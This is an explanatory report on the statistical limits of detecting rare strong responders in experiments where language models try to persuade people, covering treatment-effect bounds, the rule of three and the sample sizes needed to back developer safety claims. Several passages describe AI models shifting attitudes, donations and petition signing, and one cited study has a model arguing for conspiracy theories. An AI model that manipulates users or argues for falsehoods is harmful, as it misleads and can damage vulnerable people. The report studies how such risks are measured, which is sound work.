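# Statistical limits of detecting rare strong responders in persuasion experiments

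## What a persuasion experiment reports and what its average leaves out

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or a conversation changes what people think or do. Researchers ask participants for their opinion on an issue, expose a randomly chosen group of them to the persuasion, and then ask again. Political scientists have long used the method to study campaign advertisements and door-to-door canvassing. In recent studies, the persuader is often a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which holds a written conversation with each participant and argues for a position the researchers picked.

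The main result of a persuasion experiment is nearly always an average. For example, participants who talked to the AI might end up ten points closer to its position than participants who did not. An average is a good summary if people respond in roughly similar ways, but it gives very little information about someone who responds far more strongly than everyone else. If such people are rare enough, researchers can miss them altogether. Missing them matters because a released AI system may talk to hundreds of millions of people. If one person in ten thousand responded very strongly, a system with 300 million users would have 30,000 of them.

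### How the experiment works

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and paid them about £12 an hour. In total, persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations, and many of these people came back for several sessions on different issues.

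In the first three studies, each participant first rated their agreement with a position on UK policy. The rating was the mean of three items, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to one of several partners: an AI told to persuade, a human trying to persuade, or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human or AI. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes. Afterward, participants rated the same position again.

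People assigned to a persuasive conversation form the treated arm, and those assigned to a neutral one form the control arm. Ratings change even without persuasion, because people reconsider, lose concentration, or put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. The control arm answers the same questions and also spends some minutes chatting with an AI, so it shows how much ratings change anyway. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows.

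Researchers then subtract the control arm's mean outcome from the treated arm's to get the average treatment effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion the same way in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier project with 76,977 participants.

The average effect summarizes individual effects that nobody can measure directly. A participant's individual effect is the difference between the rating she would give after the persuasive conversation and the rating she would give without it. She either has the conversation or she does not, so one of the two ratings is always missing. The change in her rating from before the conversation to after it does not measure this effect either. If she goes from 30 to 80, some of that 50-point change might also have happened after an unrelated conversation.

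Researchers can estimate the average effect even though each person is missing one rating. The average of the individual effects equals the average rating with the conversation minus the average rating without it, and random assignment lets them estimate those two averages from different people. This method doesn't work for the share of people whose individual effect exceeds 50 points, because that share depends on how treated and untreated ratings pair up within each person, and researchers never observe both ratings for the same person.

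### The running example and its statistics

The example from here on is an invented experiment with 2,000 people in the treated arm and 2,000 in the control arm. Attitudes are measured from 0 to 100, and the average treatment effect is 10 points. The true rate of strong responders, defined as people whose individual effect is 50 points or more, is one in 10,000.

Attitudes in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. In a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 50, about two thirds of people would score between 30 and 70, which is within one standard deviation of the mean.

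The standard error describes something else, namely how far an estimate would typically wander if researchers repeated the whole experiment with fresh people. It shrinks as the sample grows, because high and low scorers increasingly cancel out. For a difference between two means it is

√(20²/2,000 + 20²/2,000) ≈ 0.63 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the estimate were exactly 10 points, the interval would run from about 8.8 to 11.2. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average effect.

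Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. "Detects" usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The running example, a strong study by ordinary standards, has a standard error of 0.63. This gives it 80% power for an average effect of about 1.8 points, and it would almost never miss an average effect of 10 points.

### What the 2026 experiments found

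In the first two studies, AI moved attitudes an average of 13.9 points further than the neutral conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether skilled humans could match that, and they gave the humans a fair amount of help. Most types of persuader competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did paid research on them, and 43 of them returned for a second round after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

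| Human persuaders | Conversations | Their effect against control (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random Prolific workers | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
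| 19 professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Every interval lies well above zero. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down and limited it to messages of human length, and it then tied with the coached debaters. The fourth study measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

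Most rows of the table have an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.77. The running example, with a standard error of 0.63, is therefore about as precise as good current work. The researchers recruited as many people as the Prolific pool, the schedule and the budget allowed, rather than basing their sample size on a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per class of human persuader, which is plenty for comparing averages a few points apart.

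In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. From the first three studies, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments, meaning they published their plans in advance, but they had not preregistered this follow-up. Even so, the drop is far too large to be an accident of analysis.

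On average, persuasion mostly wears off. The remaining 1.9 points could mean that every participant kept about a seventh of the original change, or that one participant in seven kept all of it while the other six went back to where they started. The average is the same in both cases, but the consequences are very different for anyone worried about lasting influence.

### How a rare response disappears

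The same ambiguity gets much worse when strong responders are rare. In the running example, one person in 10,000 moves 50 points, which adds 50 divided by 10,000, or 0.005 points, to the average. The standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, about 126 times larger.

Most treated arms of 2,000 people would contain no strong responder. Even if an arm did include one, that person would raise the treated mean by only 50/2,000, or 0.025 points. This is a twenty-fifth of the standard error, too small to notice in the averages.

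If the conversation affected only this one person in 10,000, the study would find a statistically significant average effect about 5% of the time, roughly as often as if the conversation had affected nobody. The test therefore has practically no power to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers usually adjust for the rating that participants gave before the conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, because much of the spread in final attitudes was already there at the start. If the ratings before and after the conversation had a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment would cut the standard error from 0.63 to about 0.38. This would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the standard error would still be 76 times larger than the contribution of the strong responders.

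A bigger sample would not rescue the average either. Bringing the standard error down to 0.005 points would take 32 million people in each arm. And even then an extra 0.005 points could just as well come from everybody moving by 0.005 points. A mean adds up all the individual effects and throws away how they were distributed, so no amount of precision in the mean brings the distribution back. (How many people a study needs if it looks for strong responders directly is a separate calculation, with a less hopeless answer.)

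In real data, treatments with similar average effects can differ in how many large responses they produce. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which argued either for the theory or against it. Average belief moved substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Yet arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, a difference the averages don't show. These were observed changes, though, and they must have been far more common than one in 10,000 for a difference in their number to show up among 4,000 people.

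The choice of outcome can hide large responses too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants, who answered on a five-point scale. For the main results, they reduced each answer to support or no support. In their first experiment, AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points against a placebo video, with a standard error of 0.9. This estimate is precise and easy to interpret, but with a binary outcome, a participant who went from strong opposition to strong support counts the same as one who went from neutral to mild agreement.

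Hackenburg and colleagues looked for extreme individuals among the persuaders, not among the people being persuaded. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two studies, and the best was 4 points below the AI. These estimates were possible because each persuader had held several conversations, whose results could be averaged. The average number of conversations ranged from about 8 for the random Prolific workers to about 25 for the coached debaters. They also estimated that a new persuader from any class would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That figure comes from a bell curve fitted to the persuaders they had, so it is partly an assumption about the shape of the curve's far end. Individual effects can't be estimated this way for the people being persuaded, because each person can have a first conversation about an issue only once.

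### Why anyone would need to know

AI developers have begun to argue that particular models are safe to release because they cannot persuade well enough to cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model as an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the listed dangerous capability levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. One level covers harmful manipulation, which the company defines as the capacity to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached this level. The evidence included an experiment in which 421 Prolific participants talked to the chatbot and 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The company compared the two groups as wholes.

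A group comparison is the right kind of evidence for a danger that works by shifting most people somewhat. But some harms need only a few people, such as one who hands over their savings or acts violently on a belief they did not hold a month earlier. If a model had that effect on one user in 10,000, its average effect could still look moderate. If a study of a few thousand people finds a moderate average and nobody seems to have responded dramatically, how common could strong responders still be among the people who will use the system?

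## Deciding what counts as a strong response

Estimating how common strong responders are requires a definition of a strong response. Researchers have to set that definition before they see the data, because strong responses are so rare that a single participant can decide the result. Suppose one of the 2,000 treated people moved 48 points and everyone else moved less than 45. The study would find one strong response in 2,000 with a threshold of 45 points, but none with a threshold of 50. Researchers who already knew about the 48-point change couldn't choose between those thresholds impartially.

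A definition of a strong response specifies whether the response is an attitude or an action, how large it must be, how long it must last, and whether it reflects a characteristic of the person or of the occasion.

### Attitude or action

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes because they are easy to measure, but the harms that worry people are mostly actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested how well attitudes stand in for actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and click a button. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive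 one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on attitudes predicted these effects on signing poorly. Across the 15 versions of the treatment in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. Their 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

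Comparing prompts gives better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue shifted support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by slightly less than they did (12 points compared with 13). In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at collecting signatures.

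Attitudes moved mainly among participants who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. On the running example's scale from 0 to 100, nobody whose rating would otherwise be above 50 can be 50 points higher, so a definition based on attitudes leaves out about half the population. That half includes people who already agreed and who do something drastic about it after the conversation.

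A researcher worried about ruinous donations or violence should measure the closest action that is ethical to test, though it may not be very close. Signing a petition requires little effort or sacrifice, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and their experiments can't show whether the effects carry over to actions that require much more.

### How far, and for how long

A natural definition of a strong response is changing sides. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues looked separately at participants who had opposed the position they would hear arguments for. Of these opponents, 48% supported the position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader.

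By that definition, strong responders are nearly half of all opponents, and a study of a few hundred people would find plenty. But the definition counts someone who moves only 10 points, from 45 to 55, which is the average effect in the running example, and excludes someone who moves 40 points, from 5 to 45, because that person is still an opponent. Some of the 48% might also have crossed the midpoint after a neutral conversation.

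A threshold of 50 points is far stricter, at five times the average effect and two and a half standard deviations. It also gives some protection against slips when the rating is the mean of three items, as it was in those experiments. One misplaced slider can shift the mean by at most 33 points, so a 50-point change requires changes in at least two items.

Still, the scale doesn't show where harm begins, so the choice of 50 is a judgment. Researchers can reduce this problem by specifying two or three thresholds in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

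The definition also needs a date, because average effects fade a great deal within months, and a 50-point change that is gone by the following week differs from one that lasts. A strong responder at six months is someone whose rating at six months is 50 points away from what it would have been then without the conversation. Measuring this requires following up the control arm too, and both arms lose more participants with each month of waiting. The date matters much less for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a fraudster.

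### A kind of person or a kind of moment

A participant who moves 50 points may be someone whom a good arguer can always move that far, or an ordinary participant who was tired, had just quarreled with a friend, and happened to hear the one argument that suited her. A study with one conversation per person counts both the same way.

The difference is large in a deployed population. Suppose 300 million users each have 100 persuasive conversations. If one user in 10,000 responds strongly every time, the same 30,000 people account for all the strong responses. If instead every conversation with any user has a one-in-10,000 chance of a strong response, about 1% of users, or 3 million people, will have at least one. A developer could try to find and protect the 30,000 in the first case, but the 3 million in the second are no more susceptible than other users.

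Medical researchers repeat treatments to tell whether a patient did better because of the drug or because of something else, such as the season. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a trial in which each patient takes four blood pressure drugs, one at a time, and then takes two of them again. *Response heterogeneity*, which deals with psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that such designs assume the first treatment has worn off before the next begins, which may not hold for psychological therapies. The assumption is at least as doubtful for arguments, because people remember them. A persuasion study can switch to a new issue for the second conversation, but then a different response may come from the issue rather than the person.

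The running example takes the simplest option throughout: its 50-point threshold applies to an attitude measured right after a single conversation.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Even with the definition settled, people use "the share of strong responders" for different things.

One of them is the excess share of extreme outcomes. Researchers take the share of treated participants who end above a high mark, say 90, and subtract the share of controls who do. A randomized experiment can easily estimate this excess, but it is not the share of people who responded strongly. Suppose the outcomes in the running example follow bell curves centered on 50 in the control arm and 60 in the treated arm. Then 6.7% of treated people and 2.3% of controls end above 90, an excess of 4.4 percentage points. The same excess would appear if the conversation moved everyone by exactly 10 points,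 because the additional people above 90 would have scored between 80 and 90 without the conversation.

*Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a critique of Alzheimer's drug trials, objects to "responder" rates because a trivially small benefit can push borderline patients past the cutoff and so raise the number of reported responders. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* describes the cruder mistake of ranking only the treated patients by how much they improved and calling the top ones responders, even though improvement also varies among patients on a placebo.

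This report defines strong responders as people with large individual effects. Someone judging the safety of a system would want to know what share of people are strong responders.

The average effect in an identifiable group, such as people over 70 who live alone, is different again. Statisticians call it a conditional average treatment effect. Treatment is randomly assigned within the group as well as across the whole sample, so researchers can estimate this average in the usual way. It helps them decide whom to protect. But a group could have an average effect of 15 points without containing any strong responders, and strong responders elsewhere may share no trait that researchers measured.

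### Why an experiment cannot count strong responders

The table shows two imaginary populations of six people each. Their ratings are the same without the conversation. After the conversation, both populations have the same set of six ratings, but different people give them.

| Person | Rating without the conversation | Population A: rating with it | Population A: effect | Population B: rating with it | Population B: effect |
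|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | +10 | 80 | +60 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | +10 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | +10 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | +10 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | +10 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 70 | 80 | +10 | 70 | 0 |

In population A, everyone moves 10 points and there are no strong responders. In population B, one person in six moves 60 points and the others don't move. The average effect is 10 points in both.

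If each population had millions of people in the same proportions, and an experiment assigned half of them to the conversation, the control ratings in both populations would be spread evenly over 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the treated ratings over 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The mean, the spread and every percentile would be the same in A and B. However many people took part, we couldn't tell A from B using the final ratings, because the populations differ only in which treated rating belongs with which control rating.

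This is what partial identification means. Unlimited data would fix both distributions of outcomes exactly and still leave a range for the share of strong responders. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, describe this as the general situation even in randomized experiments. They also explain why the share matters regardless: a small proportion of severe reactions to a vaccine can be decisive for whether to use it. (They develop randomization tests for individual effects, which rely only on the random assignment, but those tests face the same range.)

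Economists encountered this problem when evaluating social programs. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) analyzed a US job training experiment and showed that such experiments generally determine the mean effect but not the median effect or the distribution of effects. One exception is a program that affects everyone equally. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reported that people's responses differed in important ways, and that classical probability inequalities did little to narrow down what those differences were.

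### How wide the range is

The range has exact limits, called Makarov bounds. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, trace them to Andrey Kolmogorov's question about the sum of two random quantities when only their separate distributions are known. Makarov answered it in 1981. The same reasoning applies to an individual effect, which is the difference between two such quantities.

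In the running example, strong responders make up at most 32% of people. Anyone whose rating would be above 30 without the conversation and below 80 with it has an effect smaller than 50 points. So every strong responder would be at 30 or lower without the conversation, or at 80 or higher with it. With the bell curves centered on 50 and 60, about 16% of control ratings are at 30 or lower and about 16% of treated ratings are at 80 or higher, which adds up to the 32% limit.

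Any other pair of marks 50 points apart, such as 20 and 70, gives a valid ceiling too. The best ceiling is the lowest one. Write F₁(y) for the share of treated ratings at or below y, F₀(y) for the same share among controls, and t for the threshold. The share of people with an effect above t then lies between

floor = the largest value, over all y, of F₀(y − t) − F₁(y), or zero if that is negative

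and

ceiling = 1 − the largest value, over all y, of F₁(y) − F₀(y − t).

The floor is above zero only when the arms differ drastically. For example, if 30% of controls were below 20 and only 25% of treated people were below 70, treatment must have moved at least 5% of people from below 20 to 70 or higher.

Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets*, worked out what these expressions become when both arms follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s. If the average effect is a and the threshold t is larger than a, the floor is zero and

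ceiling = 2 × Φ(−(t − a) / 2s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the running example, (50 − 10)/(2 × 20) is 1, and twice Φ(−1) is 31.7%. So a perfectly run experiment with unlimited participants would show only that somewhere between none and 32% of people are strong responders. The true rate in the example is one in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 70 points would lower the ceiling to 13%, which is still useless for this purpose.

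Knowing people's attitudes before the conversation makes the bounds much tighter. Researchers can calculate the bounds separately for people who gave the same initial rating and then average the results. The bounds then depend on how much the final ratings vary among people who started at the same place. If that spread is 10 points instead of 20, the upper bound on the share of strong responders drops from 32% to 4.6%.

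A spread of 10 points requires a correlation of about 0.87 between the ratings before and after. With the earlier correlation of 0.8, the spread would be 12 points and the ceiling 9.6%. Lowering the ceiling to one in 10,000 would require a spread of about 5 points, which means a correlation of 0.97, and few attitude questions are likely to be that stable. These figures also assume an average effect of 10 points at every starting attitude, which the petition experiments make doubtful.

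A real study has to estimate the limits from its sample. With 2,000 people per arm, sampling error would add roughly 2 points on either side of the 32%. The obvious estimate, which puts the observed shares into the formula, is also biased. Fan and Park found that it tends to make the range too narrow, and they propose a correction. The search for the largest difference picks up chance differences, so the estimated ceiling tends to be too low, which would make a safety claim falsely reassuring.

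### Assumptions that would narrow it

Du and Li describe how ratings would have to pair up to reach a limit like the 32% ceiling. Here, the people with the lowest 32% of control ratings would need to have the highest 32% of treated ratings, matched in order. Since the average effect is only 10 points, the other 68% would then have to move backwards by about 11 points on average. Nobody would expect a persuasive conversation to do that, so it is reasonable to ask which milder assumptions would rule it out.

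Fan and Park give formulas for three simpler pairings. Applied to the running example, they produce the following shares of strong responders.

| How ratings with and without the conversation pair up | Spread of 20 points | Spread of 10 points, after using earlier attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their rank | 0% | 0% |
| The two ratings are unrelated | 7.9% | 0.23% |
| The ranks reverse completely | 15.9% | 2.3% |
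| The pairing with the most strong responders | 31.7% | 4.6% |

People's attitudes after the two kinds of chat surely pair up more like the first row than the third. Someone who would strongly oppose a policy after a neutral chat would usually be among its less enthusiastic supporters after a persuasive one. Clements and colleagues likewise had to assume a strong positive relationship between the two outcomes to get plausible results from their job training data.

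The word "strong" is not precise enough for rare events. Suppose the two ratings follow a joint bell curve. About 8 people in 10,000 are strong responders if the correlation between the ratings is 0.8, but only about 4 in a million are if it is 0.9, a 200-fold difference. No experiment can observe this correlation.

A study looking for rare strong responders can't assume rank preservation, which means that everyone keeps exactly the same rank. The assumption does give a single answer, because the difference between the arms at any percentile is then the effect on the people at that percentile. But it rules out rare strong responders, because they change rank. In the running example, a person who goes from 30 to 80 climbs from the 16th percentile of the control ratings to the 84th percentile of the treated ones. In population B, the lowest-ranked person becomes the highest-ranked.

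A weaker assumption is that the conversation moves nobody down the scale. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (Kim, 2014) derives the best possible bounds under this condition. In the running example, the bound follows from the fact that any upward move of 50 points has to reach or cross 30 or 80. 15.9% of controls are below 30, compared with 6.7% of treated people. If nobody moves down, the difference of 9.2 percentage points is the share of people who reached or crossed 30. The same calculation at 80 also gives 9.2, so at most about 18% of people are strong responders.

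That is a real improvement on 32%, but the assumption adds little once researchers have used earlier attitudes, lowering the ceiling only from 4.6% to 4.3%. It also doesn't help distinguish population A from population B, since nobody moves backwards in either.

Persuasion data only weakly support the assumption that a treatment never moves anyone opposite to the expected direction. Kim applied this assumption to smoking and birth weight, where it is reasonable to suppose that smoking never makes a baby heavier. Arguments, however, can annoy people and push them the other way. Even without backlash, imprecise slider placement would make some individual effects negative. The bounds change gradually as the share of exceptions grows, so a few exceptions would matter little, but noisy ratings would produce many.

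An experiment can't confirm the assumption, but it can sometimes refute it, for instance if more treated people than controls end up at the hostile end of the scale. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the Makarov bounds to the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off. That share also comes out as a range. In the running example, the conversation could have moved anywhere from 0 to 80% of people backwards.

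### Outcomes that hardly anyone reaches without persuasion

The range is narrow if the outcome is an action that almost nobody takes without the conversation. For a yes-or-no action, the share of people who act because of the conversation is at least the treated share minus the control share and at most the treated share. If 11 in 100,000 treated people and 1 in 100,000 controls send money to a stranger, the conversation caused between 10 and 11 people in 100,000 to do it. The range is never wider than the control share, and it requires no assumption about ranks or backlash.

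The floor is also informative for common actions. If the estimates from the petition experiments are right, at least 12.8% of people in the first and 19.7% in the second signed only because of the conversation. The ceiling is less useful there, because it includes everyone in the treated arm who would have signed anyway.

Researchers who have to measure attitudes can imitate a rare action by choosing a demanding outcome in advance, such as starting below 20 and ending above 90. If practically no control who starts below 20 ends above 40, then nearly every treated person who makes that jump is a strong responder by the 50-point definition. The experiment can estimate how much more common the jump is in the treated group than in the control group, and that difference is then close to the share of people who made the jump because of the conversation. It understates the total share of strong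 responders because it misses others, such as those who went from 35 to 85.

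## How many people are needed to see a one-in-ten-thousand response

Suppose researchers had an outcome even cleaner than a jump from below 20 to above 90, so that they recognized every strong responder without error and nobody in the control arm looked like one. The numbers below show how many people they would have to treat before a one-in-10,000 response turned up. A real study that recruits people at random will need more, because some controls do appear to respond strongly.

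### The chance of seeing anyone at all

Write p for the share of strong responders in the population and n for the number of treated people. A randomly chosen person has a chance of 1 − p of not being a strong responder. For n people chosen independently, the chance that none of them is one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the running example, p is 0.0001 and n is 2,000, so the expected number of strong responders is 0.2. The treated arm would have no strong responders in about 82% of such experiments (0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.82) and exactly one in most of the other 18%.

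The 18% of experiments that find a strong responder would overestimate the rate at least fivefold, because even one case among 2,000 people is a rate of 1 in 2,000. The rest would observe a rate of zero.

Treating 10,000 people yields one strong responder on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%, because some samples of that size contain two or three and others contain none.

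| Goal, if 1 person in 10,000 is a strong responder | Treated people |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of at least one case | 6,900 |
| 80% chance of at least one case | 16,100 |
| 95% chance of at least one case | 30,000 |
| 95% chance of at least two cases | 47,400 |
| 95% chance of at least three cases | 63,000 |
| Ten cases expected | 100,000 |

These numbers are large, but far smaller than the 32 million people per arm that a study of the average would need. A big developer could also afford them. Paying 30,000 people for 20-minute sessions would cost about £120,000 at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid in their experiments with debaters and canvassers.

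The number of strong responders a study needs to find depends on what the researchers want to know. A single case shows that strong responses happen, if everyone trusts the measurement, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often. Even ten cases among 100,000 people leave a 95% interval from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400, a nearly fourfold range.

### What zero cases rule out

Finding no strong responders is still informative, because that result would be very unlikely if they were common. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of finding none among 2,000 people would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 500 the chance would be 1.8%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 13.5%, which is hardly surprising.

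The upper confidence limit is the rate at which finding nobody has a chance of exactly 5%. It solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983) presented it to doctors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30.

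If a sample of 2,000 people contains no strong responders, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 1 in 667, and the exact equation gives 1 in 668. Both limits are about 15 times the true rate in the running example. The result is also compatible with a population that has no strong responders.

Statistical software may give a different number for the same data. A standard 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. GraphPad's software manual page *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that with zero cases, the lower end is zero and the upper end is a 97.5% limit. For 2,000 people, that limit is 1 in 542.

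A confidence limit uses only the study's data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that researchers should combine those data with what they already know. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can cause errors in later calculations. For example, a planner who treats 1 in 668 as the expected rate would greatly overstate the expected harm.

The Bayesian alternative depends heavily on the starting opinion, or prior. Suppose an expert's best guess before the study is 1 in 10,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999). If the study finds no cases among 2,000 people, her best guess becomes 1 in 12,000 and her upper bound 1 in 4,000. That bound is six times lower than the plain limit of about 1 in 670, but almost all of the difference comes from what she believed beforehand. Two common priors meant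 to be neutral also give different expected rates from the same data, about 1 in 2,000 for the uniform prior and 1 in 4,000 for the Jeffreys prior.

Experience with similar treatments can justify prior beliefs about a drug or operation. Almost no comparable records exist of rare responses to persuasion, so a safety claim should at least report the limit calculated from the data alone, alongside any figure that includes prior beliefs.

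### When one, two or three cases appear

The rule of three works only for zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this among its main shortcomings, because it makes comparisons with studies that did find cases awkward. The underlying logic still applies, though. The upper limit is the rate at which seeing this few cases, or fewer, has a 5% chance. For one case that means solving

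(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no cases and the second is the chance of exactly one. For rare events the solution is again a fixed number divided by n.

| Strong responders found | Upper limit | With 2,000 treated people | Treated people for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 668 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 422 | 47,400 |
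| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 318 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 258 | 77,500 |

The last column matters to a developer who wants to show that strong responders are rarer than 1 in 10,000. A study of 30,000 people can show this only if nobody responds strongly. Even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the developer's threshold, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 30,000 responds strongly, and a single case raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300. Treating 47,400 people instead allows for one case and raises the developer's chance of success from 74% to 92%.

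A developer can't get the same protection by testing 30,000 people and adding more whenever a case appears. That gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass, so the 5% error rate no longer holds. Researchers have to set the sample size, or a rule for extending it, in advance.

### What real studies could rule out at best

Published persuasion studies are often larger than the running example. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The table also includes Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments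 with debaters and canvassers, and their earlier project on what makes AI persuasive.

The limits assume that every participant talked to a persuasive AI and that nobody responded strongly. None of these studies reported how many people responded strongly, so the table shows what studies of these sizes could have shown, not what they found.

| Study | People | Best possible upper limit | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 responder |
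|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 | 1 in 770 | 21% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against human experts | 6,923 | 1 in 2,310 | 50% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, nine experiments | 10,101 | 1 in 3,370 | 64% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, what makes AI persuasive | 42,357 | 1 in 14,100 | 99% |

Only the largest experiment has a detection limit below 1 in 10,000. For the experiment in Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, in which 421 people talked to the chatbot, the limit was at best 1 in 141.

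The real limits would be weaker, because not everyone in these studies talked to a persuasive AI. In the experiments with human experts, about a third of the conversations were with human persuaders, and others were neutral chats. Akbulut and colleagues had a control group that read information cards. If a third of their participants were in that group, the best limit would weaken from 1 in 3,370 to about 1 in 2,250.

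Studies can also miss a rare strong responder who drops out. In the 42,357-person project, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants, depending on the experiment, left after random assignment without giving a final rating. Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by assuming that these people had kept their initial attitudes, and the main findings barely changed. That check is sensible for an average, but it assumes that no dropout responded strongly. A 3% dropout rate is 300 people in every 10,000, and the one strong responder could be among them, especially if being deeply affected by a conversation makes someone less likely to finish the survey.

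### Why people count and conversations don't

The experiments with human experts included 18,978 conversations but only 6,923 people. The best limit is therefore 1 in 2,310, not the 1 in 6,340 that would result from using the number of conversations as n. The analysis of attitudes has more conversations per person, with 16,088 from 4,055 people, or about four each, so the best limit for a strong change in attitude is about 1 in 1,350.

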